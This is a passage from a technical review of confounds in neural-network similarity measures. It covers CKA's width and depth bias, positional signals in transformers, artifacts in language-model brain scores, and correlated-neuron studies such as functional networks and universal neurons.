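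In a larger test, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each was significantly closer to the ImageNet network than random networks were to one another. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, all 50 passed under adjusted CKA. Under ordinary CKA, none passed against random networks with added noise, and 28 percent passed against random networks with shuffled weights. From the fifth block on, no more than 4 percent passed under either score. The later layers may really differ, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have different categories. Cui and colleagues also suspect that a straight line no longer captures the influence of the pixels at that depth.

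The benefit of the adjustment varied widely between tasks. When a language model was fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, the versions for languages closer to English should have stayed more similar to the original model. The rank correlation between closeness to English and similarity to the original was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the adjusted score. In another task, a network's similarity to the best network was used to predict how close their accuracies on corrupted images would be. There, the adjustment raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

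Adjusting for input similarity is appropriate for measuring what training has added. But if two networks both keep similar-looking images together, they do share that property, and the regression removes it from the score.

Untrained language models also score high. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between randomly initialized ones. They attribute the higher figure to the shared architecture. The prompts may also contribute, since they came from four benchmarks. Part of both figures may be chance, because all these models have vectors with more coordinates than there were problems.

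### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

Suppose two layers have $d$ coordinates each, all independent and equally variable, and are completely unrelated. The true covariances are all zero, but in a sample of $n$ inputs each comes out slightly above or below zero. CKA adds up the squares of all $d^2$ of them. The result is roughly

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers would score about 0.5 if they had 1,024 coordinates and 0.8 if they had 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these figures, but greater width still inflates the scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a version of CKA that corrects this bias. Nguyen and colleagues had already used an estimator that removes it, so the bias can't explain their blocks.

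Depth adds to the problem when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Both effects matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on one shared model of reality, even if some models learn from images and others from text. More capable models are usually also wider and deeper. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured how much of the convergence remains after correcting for width and depth:

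1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs in one model, so that the vector for one image is now paired with the vector for some other image's caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Recompute all the scores and again record the highest. Repeat this with, for example, 200 shuffles.
4. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed.
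5. Rescale the original result $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. The threshold is higher for wide models because their shuffled scores are higher. It is also higher for deep models because each shuffle is scored by its best pair of layers, and deep models have more pairs.

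Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images and their texts from Wikipedia. Before calibration, CKA correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they conclude that most of the apparent convergence came from width and depth. They also measured how many of each sample's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models, and the correlation of this score with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of neighbors here (10 out of 1,023), however wide they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

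In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied that the agreement isn't only local. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the samples, and counted the links that two models shared. After the same calibration, this score also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbor score was 0.968.

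That is less independent than it sounds, because a minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbor. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the two scores measure much the same thing. The reply is more convincing on distances. When You and colleagues also required the models to agree on the lengths of the shared links, the scores necessarily fell, but their rise with capability also flattened out. This leaves a weaker version of the original hypothesis, in which more capable models agree more on which samples belong near each other, but agreement on how far apart they are grows much less.

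### Why shuffling leaves a shared driver in place

Gröger and colleagues calibrate against the assumption that the two models have no relationship. A score above the threshold is good evidence of some relationship, but it could come from shared content, the pixels or a few extreme inputs. Shuffling breaks all of these links at once, so the threshold can't account for any of them.

In a larger version of the earlier example, both networks have activation vectors of length 1 on 1,000 ordinary inputs and length 100 on one extreme input. The networks are unrelated on the ordinary inputs, but CKA is 0.99. A random shuffle pairs the extreme input with itself only once in 1,001 times, and otherwise the score is about 0.0002. The threshold is therefore almost zero, and calibration leaves the original score almost unchanged.

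Counting shared neighbors, chosen by distance, would fix this example because one input can't change many neighborhoods. Soares and colleagues found that if neighbors are chosen by dot product instead, a few outliers can ruin this score too. Counting neighbors wouldn't help with similarity inherited from the inputs. If two random networks both keep images with similar pixels together, they share many neighbors, and shuffling destroys that agreement along with any other.

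A vision model and a language model receive different inputs, but a property common to an image and its text could still affect the activations of both. For instance, maps on Wikipedia look alike, and their captions may follow a standard form. If the vision model detected only the look of a map and the language model only the form of its caption, the two would share neighbors without representing anything about the places shown.

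A researcher who suspects a particular driver can regress it out, as Cui and colleagues did, or restrict the shuffling. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for samples that come in groups, because their statistical guarantee fails if the samples aren't interchangeable. Restricted shuffles can also hold a driver fixed. In the networks with blocks, for example, a researcher could shuffle images with blue backgrounds only among themselves. The extreme images would then still be paired with each other after every shuffle, so the threshold would be high. If the layers had only background color in common, the calibrated score would be close to zero.

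## Position in the text and the match between language models and brains

Researchers compare language models with human brains much as they compare networks with one another, by presenting the same text to both and looking for shared structure. But people and language models both take in a text in order, so any factor that changes between its beginning and its end can make the two look alike. Position is one such factor, and in a transformer it influences many activations at once.

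### How position reaches the later layers

Attention by itself does not take word order into account, so shuffling the words of a text would shuffle the outputs in the same way and change nothing else. GPT-2 and BERT add information about order by adding a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. Llama's rotary encoding and the method used in BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, act only on the attention scores. BLOOM's method lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens.

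The causal mask conveys position even in a model without explicit position encodings. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the token at position $t$ receives the average of $t$ value vectors, and the first token's share of that average is $1/t$. The share falls from 1 at the first position to 0.5 at the second, so if the first token's value vector has a consistent distinctive feature, the strength of that feature in the average indicates the later token's position. Positions are easier to distinguish early in a text than late, because the share is almost the same at position 1,000 as at position 1,001.

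Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, followed this process through the layers. They continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including some without positional encoding. They then averaged the vectors at each position over 32,000 texts to cancel out most of the content. After the first layer, only the first four or so positions had distinctive averages, but by the seventh layer all positions did. In a version that had no positional encoding and let tokens attend only to a window of 512 tokens, about 512 more positions became distinctive with each layer. Information about position evidently spreads from the start of the text to later positions.

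In another version without a position encoding, Dong and colleagues removed the averages of the first four positions from the attention layers. Beyond position 256, the new averages no longer resembled the old ones (cosine similarity −0.18), and perplexity rose from 7.6 to over 1,000. When they instead removed what was specific to each text at those four positions, the similarity stayed above 0.99 and perplexity was 8.2. Later tokens therefore get their position from the first few tokens, largely regardless of which tokens they are. Removing the averages from the queries and keys also greatly weakened the attention sink, which may explain some of the rise in perplexity.

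### Splitting an activation into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate position from content by taking averages. For text $c$ and position $t$, they write the activation vector as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional component, $\text{pos}_t$, is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context component, $\text{ctx}_c$, is the average of text $c$ over all its positions, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting $\mu$, $\text{pos}_t$ and $\text{ctx}_c$.

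Take a single coordinate, two texts and two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Text B | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 11 | 7 |

The global mean is 7. The positional component is −4 at position 1 and 4 at position 2, and the context component is −2 for text A and 2 for text B. The value 14 is 7 + 4 + 2 plus a remainder of 1. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 84, with 64 from position, 16 from context and 4 from the remainder. Position therefore accounts for 76 percent of the variance.

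A second coordinate could have the same values with the texts swapped, 4 and 14 for text A and 2 and 8 for text B. The two coordinates correlate at 0.52 over the four cells. Subtracting the positional component from each changes the correlation to −1, because the coordinates respond to the texts in exactly opposite ways. Their shared rise with position hides this in the original values, and a shared positional trend can make correlations between neurons misleading in the same way.

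Song and Zhong subtracted the global mean from trained models' activations, then compared the size of the positional component along its strongest direction with that of all the activations. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2 and 0.78 over those of BERT. It was lower in models that don't add position vectors (0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2). The calculation probably left out the first token, because that token's very large and nearly constant vector would otherwise have brought Llama 2's ratio close to 1.

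The positional components lie close to a smooth curve, often a spiral, in about 9 to 13 dimensions. In GPT-2 they are nearly at right angles to the context components, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, so removing one hardly affects the other. The layers also change the positional components rather than just carrying the original position vectors along the residual stream. In GPT-2, the positional components after the first layer are nearly at right angles to those before it, and their average length grows more than a hundredfold through the network.

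An average over texts can also pick up content that tends to occur at a particular position, such as a headline at the start. Song and Zhong therefore tested BLOOM on sequences of random tokens, and the curve persisted. Unlike regression on position, the decomposition removes curved trends as easily as straight ones. But it only removes the effect of position in the whole input, and some sparse autoencoder latents also track position within a sentence or paragraph.

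### Brain scores

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict recordings from the brains of people reading or hearing the same text. For each recording site, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the response from the activations in one layer, then test it on data they held back. One common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the regression}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the training average}}.$$

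Others use the correlation between predicted and actual responses. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three datasets. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, did best, and on one dataset it accounted for all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes language comprehension in the brain. Even untrained models scored surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer design itself makes computations more brain-like.

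Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the three datasets:

| Dataset | Recording | Text | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | Short passages, one sentence at a time | 384 sentences with 9 people; 243 sentences with 6 people |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain | Eight-word sentences, one word at a time | 416 words, 97 electrodes, 5 people |
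| Blank | fMRI | Eight spoken stories | 1,317 scans, 60 brain regions, 5 people |

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. fMRI is slow, and the Pereira data contain only one response per sentence.

### Length and position in an untrained model

For the Pereira data, Feghhi and colleagues built a regression with only two features, the number of words in a sentence and whether the sentence came first, second, third or fourth in its passage. They tested it on whole passages left out of the fitting. On average, these two features predicted the recordings better than untrained GPT-2 XL did. They accounted for 98.4 percent of what the untrained model explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 100 percent in the other. Adding the untrained model to the two features did not improve the predictions on average, and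 after correction for multiple tests, it did not significantly improve them at any voxel.

An untrained network knows nothing about language, but its activations still reveal how long a sentence is. The model produces a vector for each token while the scanner records one response per sentence, so Feghhi and colleagues added up the vectors of each sentence's tokens, which is called sum-pooling. GPT-2's feed-forward neurons use a nonlinear function, GELU, that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. If the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the outputs average 0.28. The random output weights turn these averages into a fixed vector $m$, which the layer adds to every token. With $e_t$ as everything else in the vector of token $t$, a sentence of $n$ tokens sums to

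$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(m + e_t) = n\,m + \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t.$$

Suppose that $m$ has a magnitude of 0.5 in each of GPT-2 XL's 1,600 coordinates, so its norm is 20, and that the $e_t$ are independent noise with variance 1. Along the direction of $m$, the sum is about 200 for ten tokens and 220 for eleven, with a standard deviation of about 3. A linear regression can therefore predict the number of tokens from the sum almost perfectly.

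At a single token, $m$ is a constant offset, so it cannot correlate with anything. Sum-pooling multiplies $m$ by the number of tokens, which produces a signal that varies with sentence length. Averaging the tokens instead would give $m$ again, whatever the length.

The model's activations contain information about sentence position because of the added position vectors, which are random in an untrained model but the same in every text. Sentences that come second in their passages occupy roughly the same token positions, so their sums include many of the same position vectors. Length and position are therefore common causes of the model's activations and the brain recordings, and the untrained model's score on this dataset is not evidence that transformers compute the way brains do. In the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence likewise explained everything the untrained model could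 predict.

### What training adds

To find out how much a trained model shares with simpler features, Feghhi and colleagues measured how much the model adds to them. For a set of simple features $M$, the share of the model's predictive power that they account for is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{M+\text{model}} - R^2_M}{R^2_{\text{model}}}.$$

In the 384-sentence experiment, length and position alone reached an $R^2$ of 0.0147, trained GPT-2 XL alone reached 0.0315, and the combination reached 0.0340. GPT-2 XL therefore added 0.0193 to length and position, or 61 percent of what it explained alone, and length and position accounted for the other 39 percent. The $R^2$ values are small because single-voxel recordings are very noisy. Adding features can make predictions on new data worse, so Feghhi and colleagues used the best-performing combination at each voxel.

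The table shows the share accounted for as they added more features.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus fixed word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the top row concerns length and position. The fixed word vectors represent meaning, so the gain in the second row reflects shared content rather than a spurious dependency. The gain still weakens the claim that GPT-2 XL matches the brain because of how it processes words in context, since fixed vectors do not depend on context.

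In the Fedorenko data, word position accounted for 82 percent of what the trained model explained. This figure is harder to interpret because activity at many of these electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and earlier work linked that rise to constructing meaning. If that is right, position is a proxy for the process researchers want to study, and controlling for it removes part of the real match, which is the same kind of mistake as controlling for birth weight in the study of smoking.

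Other studies have used the same test with different baselines. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares a regression that uses word rate and the sound of the speech with one that also uses features from a language model.

### A model of time alone

The second problem that Feghhi and colleagues found is that Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, assigning individual sentences to the training and test sets at random. A passage's second sentence could therefore be in the test set while its first and third were in the training set.

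Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose that each response is the sum of a value shared by the whole passage and independent noise, each with variance 1. The average response to three sentences in a passage then has a correlation of 0.61 with the response to a fourth. A regression can exploit this correlation if its inputs make it possible to identify sentences from the same passage. A language model's activations make this easy because sentences in a passage share a topic and preceding context.

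To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains nothing but time:

1. Give each sentence its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 for all the others.
2. Blur the columns within each passage, so that neighboring sentences get similar values.
3. Leave the values between passages at 0, so that sentences from different passages have nothing in common.

With shuffled splits, this model predicted the Pereira recordings better than trained GPT-2 XL. It accounted for 82 percent of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 63 percent in the other experiment. In the Blank data, where scans are only two seconds apart, its $R^2$ was about 100 times as high as GPT-2 XL's.

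Sentences in one passage also have related meanings, so some of what the time model predicts may come from the text and not from an artifact. This experiment can't separate the two.

Contiguous splits fix this by keeping each passage, sentence or story entirely in the training set or the test set. The time model then scores zero by construction, because its columns for a new passage share nothing with those it was fitted on. GPT-2 XL's score falls but stays above zero in the Pereira data. In the Blank data, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL predicted no region significantly better than a constant.

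*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* had already reported that holding out whole Pereira passages lowers brain scores from about 0.35 to 0.10. The study left open whether the drop was due to timing or to the difficulty of predicting responses to an unfamiliar topic. Feghhi and colleagues reduced the topic difficulty by always including other passages on the same topic in the training set.

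Shuffled splits also change which layers look most like the brain. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. A study that uses shuffled splits to pick the best layer may therefore pick one that scores among the lowest with contiguous splits.

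Contiguous splits still leave neighboring scans on either side of each boundary. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such studies, can also drop the samples next to a boundary. In its tests with GPT-2 Small, contiguous splits lowered the scores substantially, and dropping those samples lowered them further.

### Replies and later tests

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the reanalysis to 45 models. With contiguous splits, models that read only from left to right no longer had a consistent advantage over others. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction no longer correlated with a higher brain score in any of the three datasets, at least when each model used its best pooling method. In every dataset, position and word rate together accounted for over 98 percent of what untrained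 GPT-2 XL explained.

Some of the match remained, as all the contextual models still predicted the recordings better than fixed word vectors did. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL also outperformed a baseline of position, word rate and fixed word vectors with two of the three pooling methods. But adding GPT-2 XL to this baseline significantly improved the prediction at only about 3.4 percent of voxels. Hadidi and colleagues point out that large models can overfit when recordings are few and noisy, which favors simple baselines.

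They also limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled splits. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that better language models predict brains better. Controls for position are less common. Antonello and colleagues had found a positional signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and left that part out of their tests.

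Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, instead takes the influence of position as support for the match between language models and brains, because a model without word order loses much of the structure of language. Setting the positional encodings to zero lowered brain scores by up to 0.4 on the 243-sentence Pereira data, where the best model scored 0.65. But we would also expect this drop if sentence position produces much of the score, because zeroing the encodings removes both word order and sentence position. Parra also found that models trained on proteins instead of text showed no match with the brain, which is harder to explain by position. However, protein models may represent English text too poorly to distinguish the sentences.

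Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter controls to three other datasets. To pass the prediction test, a model's features had to beat both a baseline of simple features and the best of eight altered or random versions. As *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) explains, shifting the features in time, for example, keeps their slow trends but breaks their match with the text, while shuffling the words keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order. None of Jia's 414 comparisons passed.

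This is weaker evidence against a match than it seems. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings, so in most cases there was little for the controls to explain. Taking the best of eight noisy controls also makes them harder to beat. And a model whose features do no better than the same features with the words shuffled may still represent the meanings of those words as the brain does.

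Two studies of people listening in different languages found more positive results. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. They removed slow drifts from the recordings, which should weaken any positional signal that lasts for minutes, and tested on held-out segments. Language models predicted activity across much of the brain in all three languages. But as in the Pereira data, much of this predictive accuracy seems to come from the words themselves, because contextual vectors did not consistently outperform fixed ones.

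*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) fitted a regression to predict English speakers' brain responses from the English text. The same weights, applied to the Chinese or French text, also predicted the responses of people listening in those languages. Word rate and the exact timing of words differ between the languages, so they are unlikely to explain this result. A slow trend over a recording could still explain it if the trend was similar in all three groups.

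### Position in image models

Image models also encode position, which can distort the directions that researchers take to be most important. Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden patches of images. Several leading principal components of the models' patch vectors mainly separated left from right or top from bottom. This was true even of DINOv3, which uses rotary encoding, but not of DINO or DeiT-III, which learn without hidden patches. The likely reason is that a hidden patch's position helps a model predict its contents.

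Averaging over photographs can't establish this by itself, because skies really are usually at the top. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues therefore compared photographs with computer-generated noise. For a given component and patch position, let $P$ be the share of photographs in which the patch's vector has a positive projection on the component, and $Q$ the same share for noise images. Their score for how little the component depends on content is

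$$\text{SI} = \frac{2\,[PQ + (1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the projection is always positive in both kinds of image, and 0 if it is always positive in one and never in the other. If it is positive half the time in both, the score is 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 threshold for removing a component. All six models trained with hidden patches had at least two components above the threshold, while DINO and DeiT-III had none.

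Their correction, called SOAP, needs no training. It subtracts most of each patch vector's projection on the components above the threshold and leaves the others almost unchanged:

$$\hat z = z - \sum_d w_d\,(z \cdot v_d)\,v_d.$$

Here $v_d$ is a principal component, and its weight $w_d$ is close to the component's score if the score exceeds 0.75 and close to zero otherwise. The table shows results before and after the correction. The first column gives the overlap between the main object's true outline and the outline found by TokenCut, which divides patches into two groups by the similarity of their vectors. The other two columns use the labels of the most similar patches in other images.

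| Model | Object outline, ECSSD | Segmentation, ADE20k | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPI | 66.1 → 78.1 | 31.4 → 31.6 | 70.8 → 71.3 |
| DINOv2 | 63.9 → 72.6 | 40.3 → 40.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| DINOv3 | 29.1 → 33.7 | 43.8 → 44.6 | 81.5 → 81.5 |
| iBOT | 56.2 → 60.2 | 27.7 → 28.4 | 71.5 → 71.6 |
| I-JEPA | 28.0 → 31.2 | 21.0 → 21.3 | 75.7 → 75.9 |
| MAE | 71.1 → 72.1 | 11.9 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 60.6 |

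TokenCut gains most, probably because a strong left-right component can lead it to split an image down the middle instead of around the object. With TokenCut on DUT-OMRON, another set of photographs, the overlap for DINOv2 rose from 39.6 to 43.5, but the share of correctly labeled pixels fell from 75.1 to 71.8 percent. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues tested only methods that compare the patch vectors directly, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore the positional directions without any correction.

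## Maps of correlated neurons

Brain researchers look for regions whose fMRI signals rise and fall together, and call each set of such regions a functional network. They usually regress out head movement and breathing first, because these affect signals all over the brain. Several research teams have searched for similar networks in language models, treating each neuron as a point in the brain and each token as a moment in the scan. They mostly did not first remove influences that affect many neurons at once.

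### Functional networks

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used independent component analysis (ICA), a standard tool in fMRI research. ICA assumes that the signal $x_i$ of each neuron is a weighted sum of a few sources that are statistically independent of one another:

$$x_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\, s_k.$$

The method centers and whitens the signals, then searches for the directions in which their distribution is least Gaussian, because a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to Gaussian than a single source. Each direction gives one source $s_k$, and the neurons with the largest weights $a_{ik}$ form its functional network.

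The neurons in this study are the output coordinates of all the feed-forward layers, 9,216 in total for GPT-2. Liu, Gao and colleagues took 100 texts from each of four datasets (news, Wikipedia, math problems and program code) and extracted ten template networks. They then analyzed another 100 texts one at a time and counted the networks that matched a template. Two networks matched if they shared more than 20 percent of the neurons that appeared in at least one of them. Two networks of 30 neurons each, for example, had to share more than 10.

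The most common template matched 505 networks in GPT-2, while all ten templates together matched only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, but the networks may simply be less stable in those models.

Silencing all ten networks, which together contain less than 2 percent of the neurons, reduced the accuracy of a GPT-2 fine-tuned to sort news by topic from 86.1 to 55.6 percent. Silencing a random 15 percent of the neurons left it at 84.9 percent. Silencing a single network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57.5 percent, but six of the other nine networks hardly affected it when silenced individually.

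Liu, Gao and colleagues report no controls for position, the first token, the normalization scale or outliers. Extreme tokens are a particular concern because ICA looks for signals whose distributions are far from normal. Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution but 126 for a signal that is 1 at the first token and 0 at the other 127. The choice of neurons also favors outliers, because the weight $a_{ik}$ is the neuron's covariance with the source, which is larger for neurons that vary more. Random neurons are therefore a weak comparison. A better test would compare against equally variable neurons from outside the networks and replace activations with their averages instead of zeros, as in the tests of massive activations in Llama 2.

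### Graphs that predict perplexity

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, kept the whole table of correlations instead of extracting networks from it. They ran GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 web texts each, with 256 to 1,024 tokens per text. For each text, they computed the Pearson correlation across tokens between every pair of coordinates in one layer. They then trained a small predictor that used this table to estimate the model's perplexity on the text, and tested it on held-out texts.

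For GPT-2, the correlations explained 91 percent of the variance in perplexity, compared with 40 percent for a predictor that used the activations themselves. Results were similar for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The strongest 1 percent of the correlations alone explained more than 60 percent of the variance.

Some coordinates, called hubs, correlated strongly with many others. Of the top 50 hubs in the average graph of two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 were hubs in every text. Setting the top 1 percent of hubs to zero in a middle layer cut accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 45 to 70 percent, depending on the model. Zeroing random coordinates cut it by less than 1 percent.

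Coordinates in the same layer don't influence one another, so every correlation in the graph must come from something earlier in the network, although Zheng and colleagues describe the graph as showing how neurons are functionally connected. They report no controls for position, the first token or the normalization scale. The outliers they removed were texts with unusually high or low perplexity, not extreme activations. The test closest to a control for extreme activations was zeroing the coordinates with the highest activations. This did less damage than zeroing the hubs, so the hubs are not just the largest coordinates.

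The first token could still produce stable hubs. If it is the only thing that two coordinates have in common, their correlation is

$$r_{ij} = c_i\, c_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the correlation of coordinate $i$ with a marker that is 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. The coordinates with the largest $c_i$ then correlate most strongly with all the others. They would be largely the same coordinates in every text, because the first token's vector hardly depends on what the text says.

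These correlations also depend on the length of the text, as in the example with one extreme token in 128. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for its later predictions. Length could therefore be a common cause of the graph and the perplexity. But length may not explain why graphs predicted perplexity better than activations did, since activations averaged over a text would also reveal its length. Comparing the graphs with a predictor given only the text's length and the mean and variance of each coordinate would show how much the correlations add.

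### Fingerprints of model families

In a follow-up to the ICA study, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, used functional networks to detect whether one model is a modified copy of another. The procedure needs only ten Wikipedia texts:

1. Run both models on the texts and record the output of one transformer block in each.
2. Extract 64 functional networks from each model with a version of ICA designed for groups of recordings.
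3. Average the activations of each network's neurons at every token, which gives one sequence per network and text.
4. Compute the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and average it over the texts.
5. Take the highest of the 4,096 results as the score.

| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, its chat version | Fine-tuned | 0.949 |
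| Llama 2 7B chat, Llemma 7B | Same origin, 700 billion more training tokens | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Vicuna 7B | Same origin | 0.596 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Amber | Same design, trained separately | 0.302 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, OpenLlama 7B | Same design, trained separately | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | Same family | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Same family | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 0.377 |

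The scores separate these groups, though not by much in the Qwen family. CKA did worse. The unrelated models Qwen2.5 7B and GLM4-9B had a CKA similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.256 here.

Liu, Ning and colleagues report no ablation and none of the four controls, but they varied the number of texts, the number of networks and the dataset. Using 100 texts instead of ten made almost no difference. The number of networks mattered more. Two related ChatGLM models scored 0.32 with ten networks and 0.62 with 40.

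In the most informative test, which used random tokens, Llama 2 7B chat and Llemma scored 0.74, compared with 0.87 on Wikipedia, so most of the match doesn't require meaningful text. Token position is one possible cause of the match. Rank correlation limits the influence of a single extreme token in step 4, but it gives a perfect score to any two series of values that both rise steadily. A trend common to all language models can't explain the results, because unrelated models would then score high too. A positional pattern that a model inherits from its parent could explain them, but it wouldn't undermine the test, which is meant to detect inheritance, and would matter only to someone who wanted to know what the networks do.

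### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to the same tokens across five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random seed. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value from each of those four models.

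The highest of so many correlations can be large by chance, so they needed a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer, so that each new unit is a random mixture of all its neurons. They again kept the highest correlation and subtracted it:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right).$$

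Here $m$ runs over the four other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with an original neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixed one. Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3 percent, had an excess above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues designed this baseline to test whether individual neurons matter more than arbitrary directions. Subtracting it also removes some of the correlation caused by any driver that the whole layer shares, because a mixture of neurons that all contain the driver usually contains it too. The subtraction can remove too much. Suppose that position supplies half the variance of all 4,096 neurons in a layer, in both models, and that nothing else is shared. Two neurons from different models then correlate at 0.5. In a random mixture, the driver's contributions partly cancel or reinforce one another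 by chance. In the mixture where they reinforce most, the driver supplies about 93 percent of the variance, and this mixture correlates with the original neuron at about 0.68. The excess is 0.5 minus 0.68, or −0.18, so no neuron would count as universal.

A driver confined to a few neurons has the opposite effect. Suppose that in each model, 40 of the 4,096 neurons correlate with position at 0.9 and the rest don't respond to it. Two of the responsive neurons, one from each model, then correlate at 0.81. Mixing neurons dilutes the driver, so the best mixture reaches only about 0.28. The excess is the difference, 0.53, which is above the threshold.

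Some universal neurons respond to position, mostly in the first three layers. Both models have position neurons, but concluding that two of these neurons have the same function would need more evidence, such as a correlation that remains after subtracting the average activation at each position.

Gurnee and colleagues excluded beginning-of-sequence markers, padding and line breaks from the correlations, which removes many tokens likely to have extreme activations. They report no control for position or the normalization scale. They also mention 105 universal neurons that respond to the beginning-of-sequence marker, even though the correlations excluded it. These neurons presumably share some other behavior as well.

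In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using the same baseline and 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 percent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 percent after 300,000, and more than 80 percent of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They report no control for position or the first token.

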